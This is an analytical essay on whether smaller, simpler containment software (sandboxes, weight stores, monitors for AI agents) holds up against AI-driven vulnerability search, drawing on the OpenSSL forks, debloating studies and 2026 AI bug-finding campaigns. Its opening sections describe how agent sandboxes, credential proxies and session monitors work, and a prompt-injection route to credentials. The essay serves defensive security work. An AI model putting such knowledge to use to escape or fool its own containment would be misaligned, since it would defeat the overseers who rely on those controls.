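# Can simpler software protect AI systems from automated vulnerability discovery?

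## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Containment software confines, stores or monitors an AI system. A company that lets a large language model act on other people's behalf needs all three kinds. The model runs programs inside a sandbox, which isolates them from everything else. A store holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A monitor records or reviews what the model does so that people can notice problems.

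All of this is ordinary software, so it has flaws. AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity* observes that much of the world's older code stayed safe only because finding its flaws was slow, expensive and skilled work. In 2026, AI models that find flaws by the hundred removed much of that protection. One proposed remedy is to make containment software so small that it has few flaws. Security engineers have recommended keeping software small for fifty years, but they now disagree about whether this advice is more or less useful when machines search for the flaws. They disagree partly because "simple" can refer to several properties.

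### One request, from prompt to log entry

Suppose a user uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks which products are selling worse this quarter. The request path below combines parts of systems that NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic have described, and a real deployment may differ in detail.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the model's weights arrive at the data centre encrypted. Before the model can run, the machine must pass attestation, a cryptographic check of which hardware and software it is running. Only after the machine passes does a separate service release the key to a protected virtual machine, whose memory the computer's operator cannot read. Running code in such a protected area is called confidential computing.

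When the prompt arrives at OpenAI, a service combines it with the earlier conversation and the instructions for the available tools, then sends everything to the model, according to *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026). The model can only propose tool calls, not execute them. Here it proposes a command that would pull the relevant rows out of the spreadsheet. The service runs the command in a sandbox and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user without proposing another command. If a command needs the internet, its request goes through a proxy, a go-between program that checks the destination against a list of permitted ones. If the outside service requires a password, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password.

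Each of these steps leaves a record. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the company's equivalent system, which keeps an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result so that engineers can reconstruct a whole run. A monitor can then read such a log. OpenAI has a monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a second model reads each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

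At almost every point on this path, some program has to read untrusted data. The sandbox receives commands that a model wrote, possibly under the influence of a malicious document. The proxy receives whatever those commands send out. The monitor has to read everything, including text that an attacker wrote.

### Terms of attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities are listed in a public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE and has a year and a number. For example, CVE-2015-3456, nicknamed VENOM, was a flaw in code that imitated a floppy disk controller. A program's CVE count alone is a poor measure of how insecure it is, because the count also rises when more people look for flaws.

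The attack surface of a system is the set of parts that an attacker can send input to. Its trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The two overlap but are not the same. For example, the part of an operating system that allocates memory may never receive an attacker's input directly, but if it gives the same memory to two users, no other protection will help.

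Sandboxes differ mostly in what they share with the machine they run on, called the host. The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. A container is a sandbox whose programs share the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can give an attacker control of the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate. But the programs inside still need a disk and a network card, which a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor, or VMM, imitates. The VMM is part of the sandbox and does not monitor the AI. It interprets whatever the guest, the system inside the virtual machine, writes to the imitation devices. In 2015, a flaw in the code for an imitation floppy disk controller put cloud servers at risk. Hardly any of them needed a floppy drive, but the code was still there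 and the guest could send it commands.

Two techniques aim to reduce the number of flaws per line rather than the number of lines. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, prevents most memory errors (reading or writing outside the space set aside for a piece of data) except in code the programmer has marked unsafe. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, and it covers only what the specification describes.

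### Three things that "simple" can mean

"Simpler" most obviously means fewer lines of code, usually counted in thousands (KLOC). Among virtual machine monitors, the widely used QEMU has about 2,000 KLOC and the much younger Firecracker about 50, according to *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, a 2026 article by Edera, which sells an isolation product. "Simpler" can also mean fewer interfaces exposed to the attacker, however much code lies behind them, or less code that must be trusted, known as a smaller trusted computing base (TCB).

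Code size, attack surface and the TCB often change together, but in Google's gVisor they don't. An ordinary container sends its requests, known as system calls, straight to the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel in between, a Go program called Sentry, which handles about 200 kinds of system call itself and makes a much narrower range of calls to the host kernel. The machine is now more complicated in lines of code, because it runs two kernels instead of one, but simpler in terms of what an attacker can reach on the host. The effect on the TCB is harder to state. The host kernel still has to be correct, and a flaw in it that Sentry's own calls can reach is still dangerous, as Edera points out. But an attacker who breaks Sentry gets only an unprivileged process on the host and needs something more to go further.

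Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case where a more complex design protected credentials better. The first design for hosted agents put the log, the sandbox, and the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls in one container. This was simple in the everyday sense, because there were no boundaries between services to design. But code that the model had just written ran next to the system's credentials, so an attacker who planted instructions in a document only had to get the model to read its own environment. The replacement has more parts and more connections between them, but it keeps the credentials outside the sandbox, where the generated code cannot reach them, so keeping them secret no longer depends on what that code does.

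So "simpler software is safer" is at least three claims, and evidence for one of them does not automatically support the others.

### Where the advice comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a classic 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. The first is economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." The paper calls this principle well known, and adds a reason why it matters more for security than elsewhere. Most bugs show up in use because something stops working, but normal users never try the unwanted path that a security bug opens to someone's data. Somebody therefore has to find such a bug by reading the program line by line, which only works if the program is small.

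Another principle on the list, least privilege, supports the third sense of simplicity. If every program has only the powers its job requires, fewer programs could have misused any given power, so fewer need auditing. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They said the eight principles tended to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws, and served best as warnings.

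Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, an idea borrowed from physical security. It compares the effort needed to break a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in less than half a second. The protection this password gives therefore depends on how fast the attacker can search. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor was of limited use for software, because breaking a well-designed system usually means looking for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take.

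AI has changed that estimate. The 1975 argument also applies no matter who reads the code. If a program is short enough for its owner to inspect completely, an attacker can do the same. This hardly mattered in 1975, since few attackers had the patience.

### Two expectations about AI

The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, then excess attack surface has become 10 to 100 times more of a liability. He concludes that defenders should prioritise reducing both it and the trusted computing base. Ryan Hurst quotes this argument in *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a May 2026 post on his security blog, Unmitigated Risk. Hurst agrees and attributes the change to time. He argues that organisations could leave unneeded code and privileges in place when they had five years to clean up, but cannot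 when they have six months.

Edera draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that small surfaces were safe because human auditors had limited attention and could finish reviewing a small program, whereas AI review is limited only by how much computing someone will pay for. A frontier model can search a 50,000-line program in hours, when a human team would need months. On this view, making a program small only means that the search finishes sooner, and the flaws will be "found faster than they can be fixed". Edera's main example is a flaw that Anthropic reported in Firecracker in April 2026.

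An example with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. A large program has 100 exploitable flaws, a small one has 10, and attackers are equally likely to find each flaw within a year. The table gives the chance that they find at least one in each program.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Large program | Small program | Gain from being small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 points |
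| 1% | 63.4% | 9.6% | 53.8 points |
| 10% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 34.9 points |
| 50% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

Each flaw is 10 times easier to find in the second row than in the first, and 100 times easier in the third. In both rows, the benefit of a smaller program is several times what it was in the row before, though less than 10 times. In the last row, which is the situation Edera describes, the search is close to complete and a smaller program has almost no benefit. The calculations assume that one flaw is enough for an attack and that flaws are found independently. Neither is reliably true, but the pattern does not depend much on these assumptions. It does depend on the 10 flaws remaining unrepaired. If the defenders find and repair all of them first, the small program's risk is zero in every row.

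Dai Zovi's conclusion therefore needs several premises:

- Smaller programs, or programs with fewer open interfaces, really do contain fewer exploitable flaws.
- The code that goes was excess, meaning that attackers could reach it and users could spare it, and its job does not come back as new code somewhere else.
- Either the search stays well short of complete, or defenders can empty a small program of flaws before attackers get to them.

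Hurst would also require that the small program be the one actually running. If an attacker can swap it for a lookalike, the original's small size offers no protection.

Edera's conclusion needs these:

- A small program goes on yielding exploitable flaws however long people search it.
- Attackers reach those flaws before a fix is written and installed.
- The alternative design does not suffer from the same problem.

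The first of these is the boldest. Edera says that Firecracker's design guarantees there will always be a next flaw, and cites the Firecracker report and a decade of similar flaws in QEMU, a program forty times Firecracker's size. This evidence makes further flaws likely but does not show that they will never run out. Jason Clinton, a deputy head of security at Anthropic, takes the opposite view in *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (2026). He holds that software can be wrong in only a limited number of ways that are useful to an attacker, and he expects defenders to end up permanently ahead. In his slides, he asserts this more than he argues for it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier lists how plentiful vulnerabilities are, and how easy they are to find, among the unknowns in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security.

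Schneier also counts the speed of repair as an unknown. He is less confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch needs wider testing and customers still have to install it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* makes the related point that AI helps defenders only if they can handle the findings and ship the fixes; other defenders mostly just learn about their flaws sooner. Size may also matter here, though neither side says much about it, since a small program with one attentive team should be easier to repair than a large one with none.

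Edera's alternative, its own product, has no VMM. It runs each workload directly on Xen, a hypervisor (a thin layer beneath the operating systems that keeps virtual machines apart), and passes structured messages to a program on the host instead of imitating devices. This removes a whole class of flaws. But Xen is written in C, a language without memory safety, and has a record of vulnerabilities, which Edera acknowledges. The program on the host also still has to read what the guest sends it. A model that can analyze 50,000 lines in hours can analyze Xen and the host program too. Edera is also recommending a kind of simplicity, in which the host has fewer kinds of input to interpret. Dai Zovi, who discusses attack surface and trusted computing bases but never line counts, could accept much of this.

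## OpenSSL and its two smaller copies: does less code mean fewer vulnerabilities?

Dai Zovi's case for small programs depends on their having fewer exploitable flaws than large ones, and studies that have tested this disagree. Most of them examine one large program to see whether its longer or more complex parts had more vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt network traffic, allows a better test because in 2014 two teams each made a copy of it and deleted different amounts of code. Researchers later checked which flaws had been removed along with that code.

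### Complexity metrics and known vulnerabilities

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues compared files that had needed a security fix with files that had not, in the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. Each program had more than two million lines, and fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable. Some of the 28 metrics measured complexity, such as a file's length and how it branches. Others measured churn (how often and how heavily developers had changed the file) or how developers had divided the work. In both programs, at least 24 of the 28 metrics differed in the expected direction, so vulnerable files were longer and more complex on average.

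These differences were less useful for predicting which files were vulnerable. To meet the target, a model had to catch at least 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging at most 25% of the others. On Linux, models that used only complexity missed this target in all 100 trials, while models that used churn or developer activity met it more than half the time. On Firefox, the complexity models caught 76% to 86% of the vulnerable files. But the files they flagged, about a quarter to a third of the total, held 74% to 85% of the code. An inspector using these models would have read at most 7% less code than one picking files at random, and in the worst release would have read 3% more.

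Shin and colleagues conclude that complexity is a weak indicator of vulnerabilities, but their Firefox result is fairly encouraging for reducing code size. The complexity models mostly flagged large files, which had more flaws roughly in proportion to their extra lines, as one would expect if every line carried a similar risk. This doesn't help someone decide which lines to inspect, but it does suggest that deleting lines removes flaws. It gives less reason to think that simplifying the remaining lines would help much.

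*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) found only a weak link between code size and vulnerabilities in Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code and 66 catalogued vulnerabilities by April 2009. For each binary (a compiled program file), the study compared the number of vulnerabilities with a long list of metrics, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.281 for total lines of code, 0.276 for total complexity and 0.292, the highest, for the number of times engineers had edited the binary. A model that combined all the metrics typically found only about one in five of the vulnerable binaries.

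This weakness is partly due to how few of Vista's binaries had any vulnerability, because a rank correlation cannot get high when nearly all the values are tied at zero. If one binary in 20 were vulnerable, a metric that ranked every vulnerable binary above all the others would still score only about 0.38. A correlation of 0.28 is therefore less weak than it looks, though it is still a poor guide to any particular binary.

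Other studies have found mixed results. The review *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) cites a correlation of just over 0.5 across 52 releases of Firefox, and a Microsoft study that found no significant connection.

Code metrics also explain some of what language models, or at least earlier ones, do when they look for flaws. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, used a benchmark of about 220,000 functions from 755 open-source projects, with about 6,000 of the functions vulnerable. They trained a simple classifier on 23 metrics, such as the number of loops and local variables in a function. It scored 20.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing gets about 4. The best specialised language model scored 20.7. A classifier that used only the number of local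 variables got more than 90% of the full classifier's score.

To test whether the language models relied on something like these counts, the team compared earlier and later versions of each function and checked whether the models' predictions changed with the metrics. In three models with 125 million parameters each, changes in the metrics explained 25% to 42% of the changes in prediction. In two models with about 7 billion parameters, they explained almost none, though these models were no better at finding flaws. Weissberg and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models' analysis went little deeper than counting lines. Later evidence weakens that conclusion. The benchmark asked models to label one function at a time, whereas the systems that searched OpenSSL a few months later reported specific flaws, which the maintainers confirmed and fixed. The more modest finding that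 a few crude measures of size help slightly in locating flaws has held up.

All these studies rely on correlations, so they cannot show how deleting half the code would change the number of flaws. Big files differ from small ones in many ways besides size. They may be older or do riskier work, and more people may have changed them.

### Two copies of OpenSSL

In April 2014, OpenSSL's developers announced and fixed Heartbleed, a vulnerability that let attackers read servers' private memory. It exposed up to 66% of all websites. Two groups decided that OpenSSL could not be cleaned up from within, and each made a fork, a copy that its new owners develop separately. The OpenBSD project made LibreSSL to replace OpenSSL in existing programs. Google made BoringSSL for its own products and advises others not to use it.

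OpenSSL had 269,179 lines of C and C++ on the day of the Heartbleed announcement. Within about three months, the LibreSSL team had deleted roughly 60,000 lines, mainly support for unusual operating systems and compilers, and some obsolete encryption methods. Google deleted about 180,000 lines, including everything the Chromium browser and Android did not need. Much of the deleted code kept old systems working, which is why OpenSSL retained it. Google could drop it only because it knew exactly who its users were.

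Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, used the two forks as a natural experiment. They collected the 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL at the time of the fork but were discovered only after 11 July 2014, when both copies had been released. Neither team could have targeted these flaws when deleting code, because nobody knew about them yet. For each flaw, they checked whether the faulty code was still present in each copy on that date. They read change logs, mailing lists and bug trackers, and compared the source code for the roughly one third of flaws that neither project had mentioned.

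Of the 59 flaws, 15 were absent from LibreSSL and 24 from BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues conclude that deleting the code removed the flaws. The study's design justifies this causal claim, which a correlation alone would not, because the copies started out identical, with the same age, language and hidden flaws, and then the two teams removed or rewrote code.

They also claim "a linear correspondence" between code removed and vulnerabilities removed, but the numbers don't fit this claim. The table compares the results with what we would expect if the vulnerabilities were spread evenly through the code. The densities come from the rounded line counts.

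| | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code removed | 22% | 70% |
| Flaws escaped if spread evenly | 13 of 59 | 41 of 59 |
| Flaws actually escaped | 15 of 59 (25%) | 24 of 59 (41%) |
| Flaws per KLOC in the deleted code | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Flaws per KLOC in the remaining code | 0.21 | 0.39 |

LibreSSL fits the claim well, but BoringSSL does not. Google deleted three times as much code as the LibreSSL team but removed only 1.6 times as many flaws. It removed 24, when an even spread of flaws through the code predicts 41. The difference is almost five standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The code Google kept had about three times as many known flaws per line as the code it deleted. The count of 24 may even slightly overstate the effect of deletion, because Google's engineers also rewrote much of the code they kept, and a flaw counted as removed whenever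 the faulty code was gone, for whatever reason.

The shortfall has at least two explanations, with quite different implications for a world where AI searches for vulnerabilities. One is that the code people need is also the code where mistakes are most dangerous. A browser needs the part of the library that reads messages from strangers, and a mistake there is very likely to be a vulnerability, whereas a mistake in an old cipher that nobody turns on is often just a bug. If this explanation is right, deletion has diminishing returns, because the first cuts remove the risk that is easy to remove and the remaining risk is in code the library needs to do its job.

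The other explanation is that the experiment could count only the flaws people had found. People look harder at widely used code, so the deleted code may have had just as many flaws per line but fewer people looking for them. In that case, 41% understates what Google gained, and an automated search would eventually find the remaining flaws in OpenSSL.

### Counting flaws per line, and what the official counts miss

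Blessing and colleagues also found that four OpenSSL versions released between 2005 and 2015 each introduced roughly one CVE (0.77 to 1.76) for every thousand lines of code by which the library grew. In a wider comparison for 2010 to 2015, the rate was 1.19 for OpenSSL, 0.45 for Mozilla's encryption library NSS, 0.40 for Ubuntu Linux and 0.29 for the network analyser Wireshark.

They call the OpenSSL rate a lower bound because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. But the calculation divides by net growth, so a version in which developers wrote 50,000 lines and deleted 30,000 counts as 20,000 lines. This overstates the number of flaws per line written.

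Blessing and colleagues use the same four versions to claim that larger releases bring more flaws. They report a rank correlation of 0.8, but the four pairs of numbers they print give 0.4. With only four data points, a correlation of 0.8 or more would turn up by chance one time in six. The fork experiment is much better evidence.

The number of CVEs in the public catalogue is a poor guide to which of two programs is safer. Between 2010 and 2020, the catalogue listed 153 CVEs for OpenSSL, 6 for LibreSSL and 1 for BoringSSL. But a manual review found that at least 44 of OpenSSL's flaws had also been in LibreSSL, and at least 35 in BoringSSL. The smaller projects were not filing catalogue entries for them.

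The reductions did not last, either. All three libraries have grown since 2014, and by 2020 LibreSSL, which began as a protest against bloat, was about as large as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed. Some of this growth was presumably useful, since encryption standards change, but a team that wants the benefits of a small program has to keep deleting code.

### Debloated web applications

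The OpenSSL teams decided by hand what to delete, whereas debloating tools try to automate the decision by recording which code a program uses. Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis tested this approach in *Less is More* (2019) on four popular web applications: phpMyAdmin, MediaWiki, WordPress and Magento. They ran each application using scripts that followed online tutorials, tools that clicked and typed at random, and programs that crawled the pages and probed them for weaknesses. They then deleted the code that had not run, removing either whole files only or individual functions as well.

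Deleting unused functions cut the code by 46.8% on average and removed 27 (39%) of the 69 known vulnerabilities that the team had traced to specific lines. phpMyAdmin lost 12 of its 20 vulnerabilities, but WordPress lost only 2 of 20. Most of the WordPress flaws were in core functions that every user needs, such as logging in and handling comments. This looks much like what happened with BoringSSL.

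In the latest versions of the three applications that used third-party packages, debloating deleted at least 84% of the package code, compared with 26% to 59% of the applications' own code. It also removed all six known sets of package code that attackers could have reused to build an exploit, so it may make some of the surviving flaws harder to attack. However, a debloated application stops whenever a user needs a function that the tests never ran. How much code developers can safely delete therefore depends on how well the tests represent what users do.

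In a follow-up paper, *Minimalist*, Jahanshahi, Azad and colleagues worked out which code was needed by analysing the programs without running them. They deleted less code but removed a similar share of a different set of 45 vulnerabilities. The last column of the table divides the share of vulnerabilities removed by the share of code removed, so 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Deletion | Code removed | Known flaws removed | Ratio |
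|---|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 25% | 1.2 |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 41% | 0.6 |
| Azad and colleagues, whole files | 33% | 19% | 0.6 |
| Azad and colleagues, functions | 47% | 39% | 0.8 |
| Jahanshahi and colleagues | 18% | 38% | 2.1 |

In every case, deleting code removed a fair number of flaws that nobody was specifically trying to remove. The ratio varies too much to predict the benefit from the number of lines alone. With samples this small, the results also depend on which vulnerabilities the researchers chose. Azad and colleagues, for example, chose the most severe ones. Researchers have since applied debloating to machine-learning software.

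### What AI found in OpenSSL in 2026

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an announcement by AISLE, a security start-up, that its AI system had discovered all of them. The technical head of the OpenSSL Foundation confirmed this to Infosecurity Magazine, whose article *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* adds that AISLE had found six further issues. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, credits the company with 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. Some of the flaws had been in the code for more than 25 years. Fort is promoting a product, but the credits for these discoveries are public.

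This search was far more thorough than the one that found the 59 flaws of 2014 to 2016, so it tests the forks again. After each OpenSSL release, Google's developers publish a table showing how it affects their copy. According to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026), none of the 12 January flaws was in BoringSSL. Nor were another seven flaws listed in the April table (BoringSSL, 2026). The tables do not cover LibreSSL, which would be the harder test because it kept far more of the old code.

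BoringSSL avoided all 19 flaws, but most of that result has little to do with deletion. Twelve of the flaws entered OpenSSL after the fork, so they could have reached BoringSSL only if Google had copied the new code. Small size still deserves some credit, since three of those 12 were in modules that Google had removed in 2014 and so had no reason to update. The tables don't show how many flaws Google's own engineers have added since then, because AISLE was searching OpenSSL. A fair comparison would need an equally thorough search of BoringSSL.

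The other seven flaws are more informative because they were already in the code in 2014. Google deleted the faulty code for six of them when it made the fork, and for the seventh in November 2023. By the standard of the original experiment, BoringSSL avoided six of the seven, compared with 24 of 59 in the earlier period. If the true rate were still 41%, a result this good would happen only about 2% of the time. If it were 70%, the rate expected from an even spread, it would happen about a third of the time.

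Seven flaws are a small sample, and they are not independent. Two, for example, are in neighbouring functions of the same message format. Still, they fit the idea that the discarded code had its share of flaws and that nobody had looked for them properly. Twelve years of use and repair may instead have cleaned up the code that OpenSSL and BoringSSL shared, leaving the old flaws mostly in the neglected parts. The difference matters little to a defender, because in either case the old flaws that AI was still finding by 2026 were in code that Google had decided it did not need.

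Several of the January flaws involved mistakes in handling one data structure that BoringSSL still shares with OpenSSL. In response, Google's developers checked every place in their library that uses it and found no such mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted programs kept small to allow this kind of complete inspection.

Leaving code unused can provide some of the benefit of deleting it. Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript on servers, includes OpenSSL. Its developers judged that only three of the 12 January flaws affected Node.js, because the other nine were in functions it does not call or features it turns off, according to a summary by daily.dev (2026). The code containing those nine flaws was present but not part of the attack surface. This protection ends if someone starts using that code, which cannot happen by mistake if the code has been deleted.

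### Code age and programming language

Size, the age of the code and the language it is written in could each explain why some programs have fewer flaws.

The correlation studies hint that the age of code matters. Churn was better than complexity at identifying vulnerable files in Firefox and Linux, and the number of edits was narrowly the best predictor in Vista. Flaws seem to be concentrated in new and recently changed code, which makes sense if people gradually find and fix the mistakes in code that stays the same. Google's Vander Stoep and Rebert estimated in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If that is right, replacing a large old program with a small new one could increase the number of vulnerabilities for the first few years. If the new code had 5 times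 as many vulnerabilities per line, the new program would have to be less than a fifth of the old one's size to have fewer in total.

But age is a proxy for how much attention the code has had, and the 25-year-old flaws in OpenSSL show that time alone does not remove flaws. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the fork experiment, because all 59 flaws were in OpenSSL before the fork, so the results cannot reflect a difference between old flaws and new ones. Age could still help explain why Google's deletions removed a smaller share of the flaws than of the code, if the ciphers it removed were older than the code it kept.

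Using a memory-safe language is a stronger rival to cutting code. All the libraries that Blessing and colleagues studied are in C or C++, and 37.2% of the vulnerabilities were memory errors, most of which a memory-safe language would have prevented. Eliminating every memory error would therefore have removed about as many flaws as Google did by deleting 70% of OpenSSL, and it might have removed more of the serious ones. OpenSSL rated only two of the 12 January flaws above low severity, and both could cause a program to write outside the memory set aside for its data. One was in the code that parses encrypted messages. The other was in the code that checks certificate files (Mraz, 2026, *OpenSSL Security Advisory*).

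The best-known evidence on the effect of programming language comes from Android. Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. By 2025 they made up less than 20%, as Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (2025). He estimated that Android's C and C++ had historically contained about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. By then Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, 5,000 times fewer than in the C and C++.

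Some of that gap probably reflects age and attention, since the Rust code is newer and fewer people have had time to search it. Even if the true factor were only 100, a team would have to delete 99% of its C code to match it, which isn't realistic. Android also became safer while most of its code was still in the old languages, so shrinking a program is not the only way to reduce its flaws. But deleting a feature also removes its logic errors, such as a wrong permission check or a misused cipher, which Rust doesn't prevent. More than 60% of the flaws in the encryption libraries were not memory errors, and a rewrite in Rust could have carried them over.

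### The chance that a small program has no flaws at all

So deleting code removes flaws, though with diminishing returns in some cases. One flaw in containment software may be enough for an attacker, so we also need to ask how small a program would have to be before it probably had none.

For a rough estimate, suppose a program has 0.3 flaws per KLOC, which is close to Wireshark's rate, the lowest of the four rates that Blessing and colleagues measured. If flaws occur independently and are equally likely anywhere, a program of *n* KLOC has 0.3*n* flaws on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−0.3*n*). The last column shows the same calculation if only one flaw in 20 is useful to an attacker, which is an invented figure.

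| Size of program | Average number of flaws | Chance of no flaws | Chance of no useful flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KLOC | 0.3 | 74% | 99% |
| 10 KLOC | 3 | 5% | 86% |
| 50 KLOC | 15 | 0.00003% | 47% |
| 2,000 KLOC | 600 | practically nil | practically nil |

At 0.3 flaws per KLOC, a program must be smaller than about 2.3 KLOC to have an even chance of containing no flaws. Firecracker, at about 50 KLOC, would have practically no chance, as Edera's argument assumes. If one flaw in 20 is useful to an attacker, Firecracker has a nearly even chance of containing no useful flaws, while a program of QEMU's size still has practically none.

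The gap between the last two columns is the main reason not to take the third one literally, since not every CVE is an exploitable flaw. Ten of the 12 January flaws in OpenSSL were of low severity, and many could at worst crash a program. Three-quarters of the 12 did not affect Node.js. Nobody has a good estimate of what fraction of CVEs would let a program escape a sandbox or give an outsider a copy of a model's weights, and the answer surely depends on what the flawed software does. The fraction is likely to be higher in a virtual machine monitor, which exists to handle input from a possibly hostile guest, than in a library with dozens of forgotten features.

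The other assumptions are also shaky, some making the estimate too high and others too low. Flaws come in clusters, as the January batch showed, and for a given average, clustering makes it more likely that a particular program has none. The rate of 0.3 counts only flaws that people had found by about 2020, before AI searches began, so the true rate could be much higher. It also describes new code. Years of repairs lower the rate, and a team with a good AI system can now make those repairs much faster. For a program of 50 KLOC to have an even chance of containing no flaws, the rate must be about 0.014 per KLOC, roughly a twentieth of the rate in the calculation. Careful developers might reach that by combining a memory-safe language with a thorough search. They could also prove the program correct instead of estimating its flaws, but so far this has been practical mainly for very small programs,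 such as the seL4 kernel.

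## OpenBSD and curl: what AI searches found in carefully kept code

Some developers had been auditing their code for decades before AI was used to search it for flaws. OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security, and its developers also made LibreSSL. curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, runs in phones, cars and televisions, and few programs have been inspected more. If careful, patient work could remove nearly all of a program's flaws, OpenBSD and curl should have had very few left by 2026.

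### Anthropic's campaign with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. By 22 May, Anthropic had also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 of them, according to company figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

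On the same dashboard, Anthropic (2026) now gives totals for 2 November, which also include flaws found with its other models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
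| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, as Help Net Security points out, so the confirmation rate may be lower among the rest. Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if someone had already reported it, or if the developers are unlikely to fix it because attackers cannot normally reach that code. The model also tended to overrate the severity of its findings. Of the first 27 to receive CVE numbers, it had rated eight as critical, and only one of those kept that rating after the developers and independent scorers reviewed them.

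Some outsiders distrust the figures altogether. Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. The security company VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's published lists did not add up to the 421 fixes it was then claiming. Developers often ship a fix without announcing it, which could explain some of that gap. Neither complaint gives much reason to doubt that the model finds very many real mistakes. It is much less clear how many of those mistakes would help an attacker.

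### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

The oldest flaw Anthropic had found by April had been in OpenBSD's networking code for 27 years. It let an attacker anywhere on the network crash an OpenBSD machine, then crash it again each time it restarted. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that this flaw was the most serious result of about 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is the fairer figure. It is one data point for the work factor, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought nobody could reliably estimate for software. Almost any serious attacker could afford such a search.

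The OpenBSD case is good evidence that age and careful maintenance do not remove all of a program's flaws. It is much weaker evidence about small programs, because OpenBSD, though conservative, is a complete operating system with a network stack, file systems and drivers for a lot of hardware. Much of the containment software that people propose to shrink would be a tiny fraction of its size.

The case may not even count against simplicity. The flaw was in an optional feature that OpenBSD added in 1998 to make connections faster. A developer who took economy of mechanism literally would have left it out. But every major operating system adopted the same feature, and leaving it out would have meant 27 years of slower connections to avoid one crash that nobody is known to have caused. Few people would have accepted that trade in 1998, but someone building a sandbox now might, because a sandbox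 may need very little networking.

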